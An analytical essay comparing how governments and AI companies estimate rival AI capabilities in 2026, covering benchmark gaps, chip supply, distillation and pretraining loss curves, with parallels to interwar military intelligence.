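Historians remember most of these estimates because they failed. Manosevitz warns that studying only failures gives a skewed idea of their causes. He cites Richard Kerr, a former acting head of the CIA, whose study of the agency's analysis from 1950 to 2000 found the same mindsets and organisational problems behind successes too. Mirror imaging may have produced many correct estimates when rivals did behave like the estimator, but nobody has had reason to investigate them.

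Forecasters who were right did not always reason better than those who were wrong. Classics of Strategy credits Churchill with predicting in 1911 that a German advance into France would stall on its twentieth day, much as happened in 1914. But Jervis finds that in the 1930s Churchill fitted each German action into his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's beliefs happened to be right. Jervis says much the same of Vansittart, who wrote that "prophecy is largely a matter of insight". That judgment may be unfair to Vansittart on aircraft, since he had an informant inside the German Air Ministry.

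Hindsight is least reliable for judging forecasts that gave odds. According to Jervis, before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at 50 per cent and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan won, but one victory is not enough to tell whether the army's odds were right.

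## How governments estimate rivals' AI capabilities

American officials now have to judge how far Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) trails their own. Estimates published in 2026 range from a few per cent to 12 months, and several could be right at once because they measure different things.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score a model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American companies, sell access to their best models but keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, private. The leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can run and test these open-weight models. Officials also try to estimate a country's computing capacity, the number and speed of its chips for training and running models.

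### What governments report

US intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year. In the March 2026 edition, quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), they call China "the most capable competitor" and describe how it spreads AI "at scale" at home and abroad. This ranking does not show how large the American lead is. In the 2025 edition, they stressed China's strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, which is a judgement about intentions.

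In April 2026, the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model the office had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the best publicly available American models.

CAISI's method comes from the marking of exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question:

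chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives one-half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results. On its scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

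The individual benchmarks give very different impressions of the same two models.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
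| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The average gap across the nine tests is 14 points, but it rises to 20 if the five subject areas count equally, as in CAISI's own fit. This is because three of the tests are in mathematics, where both models score near the maximum. Small gaps near the maximum can also obscure large differences in failure rates. On SMT 2025 the models are three points apart, but V4 fails four times as often.

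In its own report, DeepSeek compared V4 with American models on benchmarks it had chosen, and V4 matched models only about two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is better supported, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

But CAISI has a stake in the results. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that the report showed "American AI dominates". Committing to the tests in advance prevents CAISI from picking favourable results, but it still decides which skills to test.

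In July 2026 America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

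An official would therefore conclude that Kimi K3 was more than half as good as its rivals if judging by how far it got, but that it could not do the job at all if judging by how often it took full control. The testers called these results preliminary, and they had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

### Per cent, points and months

Studies outside government disagree just as much. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, puts the American lead in March 2026 at 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on which of three metrics is used. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Even SPAR's highest figure was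 well below that average. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October.

How companies report their results can easily obscure differences this small. SPAR compared 194 of companies' published scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The companies' scores averaged five percentage points higher, with no significant difference between American and Chinese firms. An analyst who compared a Chinese company's own score with an independent American one could therefore see most of the American lead disappear, or even reverse. Comparing two companies' own scores would be safer, because the exaggerations would roughly cancel.

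The choice of tests can matter more than any exaggeration. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 Moonshot's newest model scored 55 on this index, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded more than half of the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra and 12 below Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, and the best model that people could download was 26 points behind. The open-weight gap that week was therefore 3, 12 or 26 points, depending on which tests were used and whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as open-weight.

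The new index relies more on tests with private questions or answers, which companies cannot train their models to pass. It also gives more weight to scientific research, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was weak. Because both changes happened at once, the wider gap does not show how much the old tests overstated Chinese models' abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than any other model on one of the coding tests.

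A lag in months is easier to understand than index points, but it goes out of date because it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a private American model had first matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed.

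Raschka compared open-weight models with private ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. The two comparisons give similar results only while China's best model is also open-weight.

Forecasts of the lag were less accurate than measurements of it. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lags on Artificial Analysis's index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December. Dborin distrusted this result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's measure put the lag on 3 December at about three months, which was closer to that steady average than to zero. This is only a rough check, because Raschka's measure used a newer index.

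Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows what a lag might mean to someone with work to do. It uses data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Mozilla found open models 4.4 months behind. The length of task that private models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag converts into a ratio of lengths:

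2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When a private model can complete a 12-hour job, an open one can complete a job of about seven hours. A user whose jobs all take two hours may not notice the gap.

### One model, two scores

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark under different set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on one set-up and 70.3 per cent on another, according to foundation results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

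The set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard version, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted version uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long histories.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this difference in July. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the standard set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every move, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for keeping the reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up makes comparisons between companies fair, and it now publishes both results.

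| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

Changing the set-up added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with the newer model added only 7.6 points on the standard set-up and almost nothing on the adapted one. Scores can also depend on how much reasoning testers allow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard set-up ranged from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. On the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level.

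Suppose a Chinese company announced that its model had scored 80 per cent using the company's own memory features. That would be ten points above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score and 20 points below Astra's adapted score. An American official could accurately report either gap, but only the second would compare like with like.

The standard score is better for ranking companies under equal conditions, but the adapted score is the better guide to a rival's capability because the rival will use its model in whatever way works best. Foreign testers may not know what that way is. CAISI ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommended, but on longer tasks it gave every model the same supporting software and budget. Some of the eight-month gap it found could therefore come from the test set-up.

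### Chips and armies

Estimates of chip production resemble the old estimates of air strength, because analysts multiply several uncertain factors:

usable chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) cites a reported yield of 40 per cent for the AI chips of Huawei, China's leading designer, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. If Huawei's suppliers made 100,000 chips at the newer yield, 40,000 would work. An analyst who counted the wafers correctly but used the previous year's yield would expect only 20,000.

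Those yields date from spring 2025, so they are a poor guide to production now. Computing capacity also depends on imports and on how fast each chip runs. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists export controls and China's still-maturing chip technology among the reasons Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

A country's chip supply is only a rough guide to how capable its AI models are. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence said that American companies use plentiful chips to get the best performance they can, while Chinese companies use chips sparingly and may give up some performance. Comparing chip supplies could therefore show a much larger American lead than comparing models' test scores.

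Military use is harder still to measure. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Center estimated that Chinese AI was 3 to 12 months behind American AI, and found that leading Chinese models scored only 5 to 10 points lower on a software benchmark. It thought these models could already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but said their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide military deployment.

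A country with slightly worse models could still gain more from them by using them more widely. Recorded Future expected adoption, more than invention, to decide who benefited most from AI, and it could not tell which country was ahead.

| Unit | Estimate for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | China is the closest competitor | US threat assessment, March |
| Percentage gap in scores | 1.4–6.8%, by method | SPAR, March |
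| Months behind, across five subjects | About 8 | CAISI, April |
| Average steps in a simulated attack | 17, against 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
| Length of task, open against private models | Private 1.74 times as long | Mozilla, September |
| Index points, open against private models | 3, 12 or 26 | Artificial Analysis, October |
| Days behind, open against private models | 93 | Raschka, December |
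| Military deployment in China | Not yet wide | Huxiu, September |

No single row shows who is ahead and by how much. An official worried about cyberattacks should focus mainly on the simulated attack, and one deciding on export controls needs an estimate of chips, for which the public evidence is the oldest.

### Two Chinese surprises

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that competed with o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model. The next week Nvidia, the American company that makes most AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history. News outlets called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

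R1 surprised investors and journalists, but it was not unusually close to the frontier. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from the previous summer, had been only 71 days behind and caused no panic. People were more likely surprised that a Chinese company had built such a model despite export controls and with apparently modest computing capacity. That would explain why the shock hit a chip maker hardest.

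R1 therefore exposed mistaken beliefs about what Chinese engineers could do with limited hardware. It is weaker evidence about how accurate estimates of the lag were. Recorded Future's estimate of three to six months fits R1 well, but its analysts published it in May 2025, after they had seen the model. R1's practical importance was also limited. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping. They do think the Chinese models of mid-2026 can do such work.

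Recorded Future preferred to compare R1 with the "missile gap", because American leaders had acted on fears that better data later dispelled. The comparison suits Chinese chip production, which outsiders still cannot see clearly, better than it suits R1, which anyone could download and test.

Americans were surprised again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that leaders in industry and government had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Within a week, British and American government testers found it far behind those companies' best models at hacking. The headline was wrong about America's overall lead, though it had some basis in coding.

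CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag was then less than three months old. CAISI had measured DeepSeek's best model accurately enough, but its estimate could not account for a better model from another company. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The Decoder reports that Britain's institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

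### Testing a rival's model

Estimates also went out of date quickly between the wars. The British forecast of German air strength for 1942 was out of date by 1938, though this took four years. The think tank's comparison of Chinese and American models used Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already replaced with Kimi K3 when the Chinese translation appeared in September 2026. Much of the dispute over whether Germany had 2,000 or 5,000 aircraft in 1940 came from counting different things, just as one model gets two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the set-up.

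The comparison with weapons intelligence fails when a rival publishes its AI model. American pilots fought the Zero for months before their navy recovered one that it could repair and fly. By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the company's best model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a download. Anyone who doubts a published score can run the test again. American officials who believed that Chinese engineers could only copy would find it hard to dismiss a result produced by their own staff.

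Outsiders had less access before the weights came out. In October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) said that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures. That was an overstatement, because Artificial Analysis had already tested the model through Moonshot's paid service. But outsiders using such a service cannot examine the model itself, and the company can change the model or withdraw access.

A company may also be able to build more capable models than the ones whose weights it publishes. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing it, and may have stronger unreleased models. A foreign government that tested the download would learn more about what everyone else could do with it than about what Moonshot could do for the Chinese state.

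Interwar officers often counted a rival's units fairly well but misjudged its weapons. Governments assessing AI have nearly the opposite problem. American testers can measure a published Chinese model's capabilities in days, but they have no comparably direct way to count China's chips or see how its army uses them.

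## How AI companies estimate one another

Anyone can download and test Moonshot's best model, but OpenAI and Anthropic can only pay to use each other's, and neither can see what the other has built and kept private. Axios reported in November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than the ones they sold. A company that judged its rival by public models alone would therefore underestimate it.

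Each company knows how far its private models are ahead of its public ones, and may assume its rival's gap is about the same. This mirror imaging is a sensible guess if both companies release models at a similar pace, but a poor one if the rival is holding back a model it cannot yet control.

### What a rival can see

Released models are an AI company's best evidence about a competitor, because it can run its own tests on them. Prices are a rough guide to a model's size, since larger models cost more to run, but a company may also cut prices to win customers. Papers and job advertisements show which problems a rival is working on, and its chip purchases limit how large a model it can train. None of this reveals the rival's training methods in any detail.

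Test scores can show when a rival's progress sped up, but not why. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts, the pseudonymous author compared companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people thought AI agents were speeding up Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had started large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI. The cause would matter to competitors because a one-off gain is less of a threat than a self-reinforcing speed-up.

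Anthropic has evidence that might settle the question but keeps most of it secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders studied what was left, including a commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) who noticed that two unnamed models on METR's chart had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be versions of the same models. The commenter guessed that another belonged to Anthropic's Mythos family because of its timing and high score.

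Even an accurate disclosure can mislead. In 2026 Anthropic said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A competitor who treated the eightfold increase in code as an increase in productivity might overestimate the productivity gain by up to four times. Germany's total aircraft output could mislead interwar observers in the same way.

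### What OpenAI's loss curve revealed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements that companies normally keep private. They cover pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

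The figures are for pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A tester shows the model some text and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69. The table uses OpenAI's figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) it implies for the correct token.

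| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Two days later METR published an analysis of data on 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. To reduce loss by 0.1, OpenAI would have needed four and a half years at the earlier rate but less than eight months at the later one. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring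 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A competitor could learn from the chart that OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve quickly, and roughly when. The chart also included an unreleased model with a lower loss than any public model. But competitors could not tell how their own models compared, because OpenAI had measured loss on its own private code.

The curve does not explain the acceleration either. AI may have been helping OpenAI's researchers, but the commenter gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms.

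The data fit this account well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the slower line falls in three years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Some of the fast improvement in 2026 could therefore be recovery from a long stall. He also reports a concern, which he doubts, that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The sample of text was small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

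Much of what makes a model useful also doesn't show up in its loss. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A competitor who had seen only the loss curve would have missed that improvement. In 2026 the same competitor might have overestimated the gain in capability from the sudden fall in loss, because two capability indices show no matching jump. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise while loss barely moves.

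Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said companies rarely share such data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR warns that the two companies used different text, so their curves don't show which is ahead. The British had a similar difficulty in 1940, when they counted reserves differently for the RAF and the Luftwaffe.

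### How far behind are the Chinese companies?

American companies are more willing to estimate publicly where their Chinese rivals stand. Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Stanford University recorded a discussion between the heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, both former American officials. In the transcript, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months, and OpenAI's Sasha Baker gives a best guess of about six.

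Neither speaker said what they were measuring. Their figures are close to the eight months that American government testers found in April, but about two to three times Raschka's figure of 95 days for Kimi K3. Raschka compared released models, whereas Chhabra and Baker might have had their companies' private models in mind. Chinese companies may have private models too. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, says they seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves.

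Both speakers work for companies that compete with cheap Chinese models, and a lead of at least six months might reassure their customers. Anthropic also wants the American government to tighten export controls on chips and act against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A lead that is valuable but in danger supports that argument. The estimates could still be right, but the two companies' agreement is weak confirmation because their interests are so similar.

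Chinese developers have different interests, and some also say they are struggling to keep up. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies expect to fall further behind because they lack computing power. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy those chips have a reason to stress the shortage, and Anthropic chose which of them to quote. Still, it hurts a company to admit to investors and customers that it is falling behind. Chinese officials and state media more often call the export controls futile, which Anthropic suspects is meant to influence Washington.

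### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation is often legitimate. OpenAI distils its own models to make specialised versions, and lets customers do some distillation too. The dispute is about companies that, without permission, collect a rival's outputs to build a competing model.

There is good evidence of this. Baker said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published assessments of distillation on their own platforms. Anthropic describes Chinese companies opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. It also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who said Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own supplies of training data.

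None of this shows how much distillation contributes. Chhabra thought the American lead would be closer to 18 months without it, which would mean distillation accounted for nine to 12 months of Chinese progress. He did not explain how he reached that estimate. Baker was more cautious, saying that distillation gave Chinese companies "a leg up" but that they would have very capable models without it. She added that each American company can see only what happens on its own platform.

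Chhabra's estimate of 18 months is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's paper. In May the company said that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. The middle of that range is the 18 months that Chhabra expected from ending distillation alone. If both figures are right, ending the evasion would add little, yet Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient. The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic was forecasting 2028 and Chhabra was describing the present, but both are probably very rough.

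The case for a large effect depends partly on Chinese models being closer to the frontier than Huawei's chip production would suggest. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic credits Chinese engineers with world-class talent but says their innovations have not made up for the shortage. It attributes the narrow gap to distillation, smuggled chips and the use of data centres abroad. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, so smuggling is clearly part of the explanation.

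Chip figures explain only part of Chinese AI progress, and analysts must judge how much of the rest came from distillation and how much from engineering. Those who underrate Chinese engineers will attribute too much to distillation, just as American officers who underrated Japanese designers kept attributing Japanese aircraft to European designs.

American attachés inferred copying from an aircraft's appearance, and sometimes from descriptions of aircraft that did not exist, whereas AI companies can see suspicious accounts collecting answers. Neither Chhabra nor Baker claimed that Chinese companies could only copy.

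Japan depended on foreign designs in the 1920s, and American officers failed to notice when it stopped. That mistake is most relevant to forecasts of AI, because testers can measure the models that already exist. If Chinese companies came to depend less on distillation, an estimate based on today's models would overstate what the United States could gain by preventing it. Chhabra said that distillation keeps a company behind the frontier, yet Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. Its developers must have added something of their own in coding, or combined the strengths of several models.

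A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with outputs from American models and one without, and compare them. American companies could also watch whether Chinese progress slows after they block suspicious accounts, though a change in chip supply at the same time would make the result hard to interpret.

### Racing and slowing down

Anthropic uses its estimate of China's position to argue for a larger American lead. It says that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate, while a wide lead would give both more time. Critics could reply that a company can use the same argument to justify building ever stronger models, whatever the size of the lead.

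The estimates imply very different amounts of time for testing. Suppose an American company delays a new model for three months to test it, while its Chinese rivals keep improving at the same pace. The company would still be six months ahead if it started with a nine-month lead, but it would have almost no lead left if it started with Raschka's estimate of 95 days.

If Chinese companies progress largely through distillation, which means copying American models, delaying a new American model would slow them as well, because they would have nothing better to copy. American companies would then lose less of their lead. Someone who thinks distillation explains most Chinese progress therefore has less reason to fear a pause than someone who thinks Chinese companies would advance just as fast without it.

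Some safety commitments depend directly on estimates of competitors. A policy OpenAI published in April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. A false estimate of a competitor's model or safeguards could still lead OpenAI to lower its own safeguards.

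Pachocki proposed using loss to avoid some of this guesswork. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought a limit based on loss had several drawbacks. According to Lorica, one is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

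In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for private models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

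Companies would also need to believe each other's figures. Each company now measures loss on different text, and its competitors cannot repeat the test. An outside evaluator could check the numbers confidentially, as METR did with Anthropic's evidence in October, but the other companies would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing most of the evidence.
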